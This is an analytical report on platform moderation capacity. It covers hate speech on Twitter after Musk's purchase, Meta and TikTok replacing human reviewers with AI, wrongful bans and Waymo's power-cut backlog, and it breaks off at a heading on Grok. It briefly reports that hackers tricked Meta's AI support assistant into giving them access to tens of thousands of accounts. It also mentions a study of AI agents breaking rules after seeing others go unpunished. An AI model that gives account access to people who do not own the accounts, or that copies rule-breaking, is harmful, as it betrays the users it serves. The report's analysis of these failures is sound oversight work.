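*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) counted hate speech using a list of 49 hateful words from Reddit communities known for hate. The team collected tweets containing any of these words from five random five-minute intervals on each day of 2022. Because people also use slurs in jokes, quotations and complaints about abuse, the team ran the tweets through Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. They kept tweets that scored above 0.7 for toxicity and dropped sexually explicit ones.

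The number of hateful tweets roughly doubled after the sale. Among 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November, the hateful share of their tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale. This second result probably exaggerates the change, because if hateful tweets became more common after the sale, a search for people who had posted them would mostly find people who did so after the sale.

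Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) extended the count to 9 June 2023 in *X under Musk's leadership*. They removed one common insult about intelligence from the list because it often didn't target an identity group. When they read 100 random posts that had passed the filters, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 of 100 before filtering. To control for overall activity, they also counted posts containing the everyday words "thing", "any" and "tell".

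| Estimated weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with homophobic slurs | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with racist slurs | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with transphobic slurs | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Control posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

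So hateful posts grew much faster than posting in general. The rise was still 44% without the worst week, in April 2023, when a transgender influencer's beer advertisement set off a wave of abuse. It was about the same size when the researchers left out reposts or used a classifier that detects attacks on identity groups.

The weekly numbers are scaled up from five five-minute samples a day, which cover about one minute in 58. They correspond to roughly 38 sampled posts a week before the sale and 56 after it. For transphobic slurs, the sample contained about two posts a week before and seven after. Over 17 months, that is enough to establish that these posts became more common, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The totals also leave out a great deal. Fortune (2022) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found more than 26,000 uses of a single racial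 slur in the week after the sale, three times the 2022 average. That count included retweets and didn't filter out harmless uses.

The paper's figures for likes are inconsistent. Its abstract reports that likes on hateful posts doubled, while its results give an increase of 70%. Likes on control posts rose by 4% according to the introduction and 24% according to the results, and the weekly totals printed beside the 24% figure imply 32%. By any of these figures, likes grew faster on hateful posts than on control posts. Most of the growth in likes on hateful posts came from the larger number of posts, because the average per post rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7.

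### A bigger collection with a smaller rise

Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024), in *X-posing Free Speech*, tried to collect every English tweet containing any of 32 slurs, from a month before the sale to a month after it. They found 1,008,111 tweets, excluding retweets.

They report that tweets containing the slurs increased by 32.8%, but also that the average number of hateful tweets rose by only 9%, from 15,337 a day to 16,658. Multiplied by the number of days in each period, these daily averages add up to almost exactly the million tweets in the whole collection, so they seem to cover all the tweets with slurs. The 32.8% may be an average across the 32 words, in which a rare slur counts as much as a common one, but the paper doesn't explain it.

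A 9% rise in slurs could still include a large rise in hate speech. Sprinklr, a software company that worked with Twitter, judged only about 15% of tweets containing slurs to be toxic, according to Social Media Today. The rest were mostly harmless uses, such as casual greetings between friends. If toxic tweets made up 15% of the total and increased by half while everything else stayed the same, the total would grow by 7.5%. The two teams' results may therefore be compatible. But Arun and colleagues had no control sample, so a general increase in tweeting could also explain a rise this small.

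They then studied 6,168 people who had each posted at least three hateful tweets. The share of these users' original tweets that were hateful rose by about a third, and hate concerning disability, race and religion increased most. New retweet links around their hateful tweets rose from 1,793 to 4,814 a day. As with the 195 users in the earlier study, the researchers had picked these people partly for what they did after the sale. The 2025 study sampled posts at random times instead of following chosen users. It found no significant change in reposts of hateful posts, but its sample was small.

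Researchers also disagree about how long the rise lasted. Hickey and colleagues found that it persisted until at least May 2023. An analysis of antisemitic tweets by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found an increase that lasted until at least February 2023. Stray argues from data collected at Tufts University that the effect of the sale was somewhat temporary and perhaps no larger than that of political events at the time. The Tufts researchers themselves concluded in Digital Planet's *Hate Speech on Elon Musk's Twitter* that hate speech had been rising since the takeover. They looked at the 20 most retweeted tweets on each of several themes, which is a better guide to what spread widely than to how much people posted.

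### The company's case

Twitter had a good reason to object to these counts. Its new policy was supposed to hide many hateful tweets instead of deleting them, and a hateful tweet that nobody sees does little harm. A count of posts would therefore rise even if the policy worked.

On 23 November 2022, Musk tweeted a chart in which views of hate speech were a third below their level before the October spike. Twitter gave Sprinklr its list of about 300 slurs for a more detailed analysis. According to The Hindu, Sprinklr found roughly 550,000 English tweets from January and February 2023 that contained them, and used software that considered context to identify the toxic ones. The toxic tweets got 67% fewer views than the rest. In July, Twitter said it had labelled more than 700,000 posts as hateful, and that these reached 81% fewer people than ordinary posts. PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech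 is 30 per cent lower since Elon Musk* (2023) reported the company's estimate that total views of hate speech were 30% lower than before the sale. In a response quoted by Fortune (2023), Twitter said 99.99% of views went to "healthy" content.

A 30% fall in views is arithmetically compatible with a 49% rise in posts, because

$$\text{total views} = \text{number of posts} \times \text{average views per post}$$

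The average hateful post would need to get 53% fewer views than before ($0.70 / 1.49 = 0.47$). If a label cuts a post's views by 81% and views of unlabelled hateful posts don't change, Twitter could achieve this by labelling about two-thirds of hateful posts. That share would be high, but not impossible for posts containing well-known slurs.

But the company's evidence that it did so is weak. The 67% and 81% figures compare hateful posts with other posts after the sale, and hateful posts may always have had a smaller audience. In Hickey and colleagues' sample, hateful posts got 74% fewer likes than control posts before the sale and 73% fewer after it. The policy can't have caused a gap that already existed, though Stray treats Sprinklr's finding as apparently direct evidence that the policy worked.

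Only Musk's charts and the 30% estimate compare views before and after the sale, and the company never published the charts' method or their definition of hate speech. Estimates depend heavily on the definition. In July 2023 the company put hate speech at 0.012% by its own measure and 0.003% by Sprinklr's. A search for slurs also misses hateful posts that contain none.

The evidence from likes counts against the company's figures, but it isn't decisive either. Likes were fairly well correlated with views in posts from 2023, so the small rise in likes per hateful post suggests that the audience for these posts had not shrunk. But hiding a post could also change who sees it. If Twitter stopped showing a slur to strangers but left it visible to the author's followers, the remaining viewers would be more likely to approve. For the company's figures to be right, the chance that a viewer liked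 a hateful post would have to more than double. A change in audience seems unlikely to have had so large an effect, though nobody has tested this.

A random sample of views from before and after the sale could settle the dispute, if it included posts that Twitter later deleted and outsiders labeled every post under one definition of hate speech. Only the company has view counts from before the sale, because it began publishing them afterward. Musk promised to release weekly figures, but Stray found only one later chart. Sampled access to current posts now starts at $42,000 a month. The European Commission has fined X €120 million for denying researchers data and for two other breaches of the Digital Services Act.

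### What the timing rules out

Hate speech on Twitter first jumped before most of the possible causes had occurred. In one count that Stray cites, tweets with hateful terms rose from 84 an hour in the week before the sale to 398 an hour after midnight on 28 October. Twitter had not yet begun its mass layoffs or reinstated the banned accounts. Its rules on slurs became stricter for a while, because staff responded to the surge by introducing a policy months earlier than planned, although some of them warned that it would remove harmless posts.

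The freeze on moderation tools did coincide with the jump. Time reported that Dataminr, a company with access to all tweets, recorded a 1,700% rise in one racist slur while most trust and safety staff were locked out. The freeze probably left some of these tweets up for longer, but it is unlikely to have prompted people to write them, since the public didn't know about it. Users did know that a critic of Twitter's old rules had just bought the company. Roth called the surge a short-term trolling campaign and said Twitter had removed more than 1,500 accounts.

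In the longer study, hate speech was already rising just before the sale. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected Musk to allow it. The signal sent by the change of owner therefore best explains why the rise began.

That explanation is less complete for the months that followed, when the rules were looser, banned users were back and there were fewer staff. Comparing types of slur helps a little in separating these causes. The same understaffed company policed homophobic, racist and transphobic posts, so if lost capacity were the main cause, all three should have risen by similar amounts. Instead, transphobic posts more than tripled while homophobic ones rose by a third. Musk had challenged the rule protecting transgender people the day after the sale, and Twitter dropped it in April. Transgender rights were also a major issue in American politics at the time, so the looser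 rule may not be the only reason transphobic posts rose more.

Twitter's suspensions for hateful conduct also fell 98%, from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024, according to Stray. The fall in reviewers that Twitter reported to eSafety is much too small to explain this drop, which fits a decision to hide posts instead of banning the users who wrote them.

The role of returning users is harder to judge. The company told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, which the regulator understood to be Australian, and that 194 of them had been suspended for hateful conduct. That is only 3%, but a few people with large followings could have encouraged many others. The reinstatements came after the October jump, so they could not have caused it, though they may have helped sustain it.

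### Spam as a better test

Spam could show the effect of lost capacity more clearly than hate speech. Looser rules and fewer staff should both increase hate speech, so their effects are hard to separate. Musk wanted less spam, so a rise in it would be difficult to attribute to looser rules. Tonneau and colleagues also found that Twitter had been much better at removing scams than hate speech before the sale, so it had more scam removal to lose.

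Hickey and colleagues looked for inauthentic accounts among the 3.1 million in their control sample. They searched for groups of accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same posts or were active at nearly the same times. They found about 4,000 to 5,000 suspicious accounts with each method, and these accounts posted about as much after the sale as before.

Other evidence suggested an increase in bots. A widely used detection tool gave accounts chosen at random after the sale a higher average bot score than accounts chosen before it. But the comparison used only 100 accounts from each period, and the difference was not significant when the researchers gave more weight to active accounts. Some human users had also left Twitter, which would raise the average score without any new bots. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks had been declining but began to increase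 after the sale. However, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, which gave people other reasons to discuss cryptocurrency.

Musk had promised to reduce spam, but overall it didn't fall and may have risen somewhat. If the cuts had badly damaged Twitter's ability to police the platform, spam would probably have risen further and more consistently, unless new measures against bots made up for much of the loss.

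### How much to blame on lost capacity

No one can say with confidence how much of the 49% rise in hateful posts, if any, came from lost oversight capacity. Hickey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their methods couldn't prove that the takeover caused the rise, let alone that any particular decision after it did.

Hateful posts that stayed online because nobody removed them could explain at most roughly half of the measured increase. About 80% of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues tracked from September 2022 were still online five months later. If Twitter had deleted all of the missing 20% and then stopped deleting anything, the number of surviving posts would have risen from 80 to 100 for every 100 posted, or by 25%. The real effect was probably far smaller, because hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, which would imply a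 rise of about 3%. Twitter may have removed a larger share of obvious slurs, which software can find easily, so the true figure could lie between 3% and 25%.

Tests of Twitter's response to user reports had similar results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported hateful posts from 100 users in 2023 and found 99% still up four days later. In a second test, 86% of 300 posts were still up after a week. The French groups that reported hateful tweets in spring 2020 had already found 89% still up after three to five days. The groups chose their posts differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Twitter seems to have been ignoring most such reports long before Musk cut its staff.

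The estimate of surviving posts leaves out deterrence. People whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards, and Twitter's users may have become bolder as they saw less enforcement. The layoffs were also front-page news, and someone who read that Twitter had dismissed its moderators might have felt free to post a slur, even if the number of people reviewing tweets had hardly changed. Counting reviewers would not measure any harm caused by news of the cuts.

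The evidence suggests that lost review capacity caused a small part of the rise in hateful posts. The change of owner and the softer penalties probably mattered more. This judgement is about hate speech in English, which Twitter was already doing little to stop, and it shouldn't be extended to scams or child abuse images.

A comparison between regions could have given a firmer answer. Twitter cut trust and safety staff by 45% in Asia-Pacific and 30% worldwide, while the owner and the published rules were the same everywhere. If hate speech had risen most in the languages that lost the most reviewers, lost capacity would be the likely reason. The comparison would require staff numbers for each language and samples of posts from before and after the cuts. Hickey et al. and Arun et al. collected only English posts, and the company ended free access to the data before anyone published such a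 comparison.

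## Reviewers replaced by AI at Meta and TikTok, 2025 to 2026

Twitter cut its staff and loosened its rules within a few months, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Meta made similar changes more than a year apart. It narrowed its rules and searched for fewer violations in January 2025, then began handing most of its review work to AI while laying off staff in 2026. TikTok cut moderators in both years.

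### Meta searches for less

Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* described the January 2025 changes as Meta's most significant since the aftermath of the 2016 US election. The company ended its fact-checking programme in the US and allowed more contentious political speech. Its software kept searching for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but Meta relied more on users to report less severe violations before it acted.

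Meta chose to use less of its moderation capacity because it believed it had been removing too much. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals were mistakes, not counting actions against mass spam attacks, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta then switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the scores at which others removed posts, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

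Facebook acted on 5.8 million items of hateful content in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. At a hearing of Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, commissioner Virginia Bell asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation. "I truly don't know," Good replied, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. He agreed that Meta may leave up content that nobody reports, but said the company was monitoring this very carefully.

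The next table follows Meta's error figures and its most changeable prevalence figure, for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change | Mistaken removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | | 10–20% of removals (December) |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content; efforts to reduce mistakes | US mistakes down by half |
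| Apr–Jun 2025 | Higher again | Efforts to reduce mistakes | US mistakes down by more than 75% |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better training for the people who label samples | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software | Little change, apart from a brief bug |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram |

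The number of mistakes fell much more than the error rate. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argued that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Rough arithmetic supports this. If the US error rate fell from 15% to 10% and Meta removed as much as before, mistakes would fall by a third. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would also have to fall by more than 60%. Users benefit from fewer wrongful removals either way, but most of the improvement probably didn't come from better judgement. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta still counted at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day.

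Meanwhile, the measured share of Facebook views that went to violent content roughly tripled in 18 months. Some of that increase may not be real, because in the third quarter of 2025 Meta retrained the people who label samples. Better training had raised the same figure before, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). But the rises in the first half of 2025 came before the retraining, and Meta attributed them at least partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It said in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

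Meta's own figures are therefore good evidence that people saw more violent content because Meta searched for fewer violations. The effect was probably modest at first. The rise in the first quarter of 2025 amounts to about 2.5 extra views in every 10,000, and some of it came from people sharing violent posts more often. Meta reported little change in prevalence for most other categories, but that measure excludes any hateful posts that the new rules permit.

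### From half of all review to 90%

Meta first used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help its reviewers. In early 2025, the models were clearing posts from review queues when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rule, which gave reviewers more time for other posts. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced systems would take over much of the reviewing "over the next few years", and that it would rely less on outside contractors.

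By June, Meta's schedule was much shorter. Hutchinson reported that the company planned to raise AI's share of review from half to 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same Financial Times report, states that the 90% applies only to some types of content. The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, but the company disputes that cost is the reason and cites better quality.

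Layoffs had already begun, especially among contractors. Meta also cut its own workforce in May, and Verdict (2026) reports severance costs of $1.18 billion. That cut covered the whole company, so the figure doesn't show how many reviewers left.

The newest company figures end in June 2026, so they don't yet cover what happened next. In the first half of the year, the share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. However, Meta had planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in the same report, so a change in labelling could explain part of the fall.

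### Three kinds of evidence about Meta

Meta defends the new systems with its own tests. Several employees have told the Guardian about wrongful removals and colleagues who are no longer there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that tested Twitter's response to reports, has counted abusive comments on Facebook. These three sources cover different periods and measure different things, although people cite them in the same argument.

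| Evidence | Period | What it measures | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign group's count | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Comments on the Facebook pages of 100 politicians | Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000 |
| Meta's tests | 2026 | Decisions by AI and by people | AI made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations |
| Employees' accounts | 2026 | What staff saw at work | Some teams lost half or two-thirds of their staff |

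### Abuse of members of Congress

For its June 2026 report, the campaign group chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. It collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and the six months after Meta's January 2025 changes, according to askhoma's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. An AI classifier picked out comments that probably broke Meta's current rules.

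Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and that hateful comments also rose more than fourfold. KSL reported in *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds* that abusive comments overall rose from about 24,000 to 78,000.

Because the same rules were applied to both periods, Meta's rule changes can't have altered the count directly. But the counts are totals, so they also depend on how many comments people wrote. Donald Trump returned to office at the start of the second period, which may have drawn more people, and angrier ones, to politicians' pages. If the number of comments had doubled, threats per comment would have doubled instead of quadrupling.

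The count also can't show how much of the rise came from people writing more abusive comments and how much came from Meta deleting fewer. Suppose people wrote threats at the same rate throughout, and the researchers' collection missed those that Meta had already deleted. To produce the whole rise, Meta would have had to delete at least 76% of threats before the change, even if it deleted none afterwards. People probably also wrote more threats, perhaps partly because they saw others go unpunished. In either case, readers saw more abuse. Classifier errors are less of a concern because a steady rate of false alarms would add to the counts in both periods and make the rise look smaller.

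Meta objected that it hadn't received the report in advance, according to Wirebyte, but that doesn't address the numbers. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had found something similar in an earlier study of 337,763 comments from January to April 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that antisemitic harassment on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress rose nearly fivefold. The two groups share a goal and studied overlapping months of political turmoil, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

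Both counts ended before Meta's large move to AI review, so they are evidence about the decision to search for less, not about the AI reviewers' performance.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

On average, Meta's new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, according to test results that Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts gave the New York Times in July 2026. The company repeated both figures in November as its latest.

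The size of these gains depends on how well human reviewers perform. If 10% of human reviewers' removals are wrong, the AI's error rate would be 8.7%. If reviewers find 80 of every 100 violations, the AI would find 88, and the number missed would fall from 20 to 12. But if reviewers find only 40, the AI would find 44, and the number missed would fall only from 60 to 56.

An average can also hide worse results for some users. Suppose 90% of decisions involve languages that the AI handles well, and the error rate for those falls from 10% to 8%, while the rate for the remaining languages rises from 10% to 15%. The overall error rate then falls from 10% to 8.7%, which matches the 13% improvement that Meta reports, even though speakers of the remaining languages face 50% more mistakes than before.

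Meta describes a sensible method, in which it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it consistently does better than existing methods. Outsiders would need the results for each language and type of abuse to judge whether the test was fair. Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, urged the company to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also saw possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material.

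It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Decoder reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one model may not apply to the other.

Meta's most impressive examples come from tasks that people did badly or didn't do at all. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Catching scams often requires combining many small signals, such as a copied logo, a strange web address and very low prices, and software can do this for every advertisement. Deciding whether an insult is a joke between friends is a different kind of task, and GPT-5.1 did poorly on similar judgements in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues.

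### "Skeleton teams"

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. An average can hide such cases. One employee said moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of them "cut by at times half or two-thirds of their staff", in the Guardian's words, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the same person had several times tried to raise a problem with a team and found that the whole team was gone.

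The Guardian's sources can see things that outsiders can't, and an insider quoted earlier by the Financial Times also complained that harmless posts were disappearing. A former Meta trainer also argued that human reviewers remain essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). But the Guardian's sources are few and unnamed, and some may fear for their own jobs. Staff are also more likely to hear about mistakes than about correct decisions, so their accounts can't establish whether mistakes have become more common. Their accounts are stronger evidence about staffing, because employees are unlikely to be wrong about whether a team still exists.

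Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and called claims of political bias baseless. In the statement, reproduced in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company also cited its test results and users' right to appeal. These responses do not address the point about missing teams.

Both sides could be right about languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier methods covered about 80 languages. If nobody could previously review posts in a language, even a mediocre model adds some protection. But it also wrongly removes posts in places where that used to be rare, and an employee would hear about those removals rather than the added protection.

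One employee worried that mistakes can happen at a greater scale because software works faster than people. Copies of a model also all make the same mistake. A reviewer who misunderstands a slang word might misjudge a few dozen posts in a day, and colleagues may understand it correctly, but a model with the same misunderstanding will misjudge every such post until somebody notices. A bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025 shows how quickly a single fault can spread, although Meta hasn't linked it to the new models. But engineers can also correct a model everywhere at once, while retraining thousands of contractors takes time.

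### Wrongful bans and automated appeals

A wrongful ban can harm a user far more than the wrongful removal of a post. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English online from Portugal to nearly a million followers. One night in March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. A week later, it rejected their appeal and told them they could not ask for another review.

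Meta banned accounts belonging to Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

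Meta said its older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence that the new AI bans people wrongly, but they are still evidence about what happens after someone is banned. Software has long banned some people by mistake, and Constantin reports that Meta's layoffs included people who judged accounts and handled appeals.

The automated rejection that Constantin describes also seems to conflict with Meta's promise in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, though the Hansons' case may have come slightly earlier. Portugal is in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals and forbids platforms from relying on automation alone. Supervision could mean reading each case or only checking samples, and with sampling, a business owner's appeal could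 be rejected without a person reading it.

A petition and a handful of cases can't show how often Meta wrongly bans people. Meta's published precision figures cover removed content rather than banned accounts. The Oversight Board has agreed to examine, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

### The Instagram breach

Automation played a part in the Instagram breach reported in June 2026, although the failure was in customer support, not content review. In March, Meta had launched an AI assistant that could reset passwords, and had begun offering it to some people locked out of their accounts. Hackers tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to accounts they didn't own, about 20,000 according to Hutchinson and 34,000 according to Constantin.

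Human support staff fall for such tricks too, but an attacker who finds a story that works on a chatbot can repeat it thousands of times, and no employee will notice the pattern unless the company has assigned someone to look for it. In its announcement of the assistant, Meta described another AI system that had stopped an account theft after detecting a login from a new place, followed by a changed password and an edited profile. A similar check on the assistant's own password resets might have stopped some of the thefts.

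Stolen accounts also create more work for moderators. A hacker can get the rightful owner banned, as in Rodney's case, so a weakness in support can add to the appeals that a smaller staff must handle.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok's cuts are harder to link to AI. In February 2025 the company laid off at least a dozen people in Singapore. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that it announced plans that August to dismiss hundreds of moderators in London. It cut trust and safety jobs again in July 2026. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites reports of layoffs in Malaysia and of about 300 lost jobs in Dublin, not all of them necessarily in moderation.

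TikTok described the 2026 cuts as a reorganisation that would concentrate staff in key offices. It didn't attribute them to AI, though it promised to keep improving safety through new technology. A specialist who checked AI quality at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, wrote on LinkedIn that staff in Kuala Lumpur had lost their access before they reached the office. If that was common, people who knew about current problems had no chance to brief others.

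The company's main evidence that it can manage with fewer people is its high rate of automation. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them using automated detection. Up to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, were removed without it. Like any proactive detection rate, the automated share can rise simply because moderators have left. A high share also doesn't mean that a platform can do without people, as Facebook showed in 2020 when it acted on fewer self-injury posts.

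TikTok's evidence of accuracy, a reversal rate of just under 5%, doesn't cover harmful videos that stay up. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, is mainly concerned about those videos. She told Elton that people catch what the software misses, including pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Former moderators who are contesting their dismissal have an obvious interest in saying this, but they are also describing work that the 97% figure leaves out. TikTok could answer them by publishing how many harmful views its remaining moderators prevent.

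### Capacity rose, but some functions were lost

Replacing people with better software doesn't necessarily reduce oversight capacity. If Meta's tests are accurate, its capacity has increased. The AI can also work around the clock, and Meta says it can add capacity in any language when needed. A surge in posts that would leave human reviewers with weeks of backlog might cause no delay.

Reviewers and the staff around them could also reopen a case that the rules hadn't anticipated, and colleagues or outsiders could reach them when something went wrong. The employees' accounts and the users' failed appeals are fairly good evidence that Meta has lost some of this capacity, because they point to the same problem. One employee said that even someone who knows a person at Meta now struggles to reach anybody who can help with a complicated case. A 13% lower error rate would not make up for this loss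 if the remaining errors became much harder to correct.

With fewer reviewers, Meta also gets fewer human decisions to teach its models about new insults or new ways to sell drugs. The company says its systems adapt quickly to slang and experts will keep training them. That may be enough if the experts see plenty of unfamiliar posts, but if they mostly see what the AI sends them, they could miss whatever it fails to recognise, as in the simulation by Lykouris and Weng in which no reviewer ever saw a harmful video.

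Meta has also been automating work beyond content review. In 2025 it planned to use AI for much of its assessment of whether new features could harm users or their privacy (Connecticut Public, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, 2025). In 2022, Twitter cut the people who did similar work. Mistakes in these assessments would show up later as new kinds of harm that moderation systems would have to handle.

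The employees' claim about languages should be testable, at least in Europe. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many reviewers they have for each official EU language and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are in each one. If accuracy falls most in the languages that lose the most reviewers, there has been a real loss that the averages don't show. If accuracy rises in every language, Meta will have a much better argument than it has made so far. Neither result would settle the matter for languages spoken mainly outside the EU, because the Act doesn't require Meta to publish these figures for them.

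## Case reports of AI systems with too little oversight

AI is taking over the work of overseeing people at Meta and TikTok, but in three other recent cases the AI systems themselves had too little oversight. None of the three is known to have followed a sudden loss of staff. At Waymo, a surge in demand overwhelmed the remote staff who help its driverless taxis. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had apparently never built the checks that would have caught their problems in time.

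These are single incidents, and most public information about them comes from the companies or their critics, so they can't show how often such failures happen. A controlled study by Vaid gives firmer evidence on the narrower question of whether AI agents break rules more often after seeing another agent do so without consequences.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before driving on. The company has a team of "fleet response" agents to handle these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

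Waymo explained the problem three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets already jammed. As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

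City officials described the effects at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

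Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. An invented example shows how a well-staffed team can fail in this way. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends a request for help once every ten hours, and one agent can answer 30 requests an hour. Five agents can handle the resulting 100 or so requests an hour with a third of their time to spare. If a power cut causes every car to send a request once an hour, the five agents will leave 850 of the 1,000 requests unanswered in the first hour. Ten agents would still leave 700 unanswered.

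The number of agents per car may also have fallen as the fleet grew, even without layoffs. Waymo set its confirmation rules during its early deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. It now says it is adapting them to its "current scale". At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how many remote operators it had per car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

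They also declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, which makes the harm hard to measure. If 1,500 cars stalled, they blocked the streets for a total of 50 car-hours at two minutes each, or 1,500 car-hours at an hour each.

Waymo's main fix was to reduce requests. It gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the example above, five agents could cope if the software cut requests during an outage by 85%, a far larger gain than hiring a few more people would bring. But the cars would then cross many intersections without an agent checking, which is safe only if those checks rarely caught mistakes. Waymo has not published how often an agent overruled a car.

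The company also gave its hotline staff more training and created a triage system for operational problems. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at the university, pointed out that staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately could miss this, so triage may need to consider the cars together.

San Francisco's supervisors told Waymo to prepare better for emergencies and asked it to help the city plan how they would communicate during them. City officials also expected the company to follow a state law on how driverless cars deal with emergency crews, which includes staying out of areas the crews close off. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal that regulators should set rules for remote assistance. A rule could require companies to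 publish their staffing ratios, which Waymo withheld.

### Grok's sexualised images

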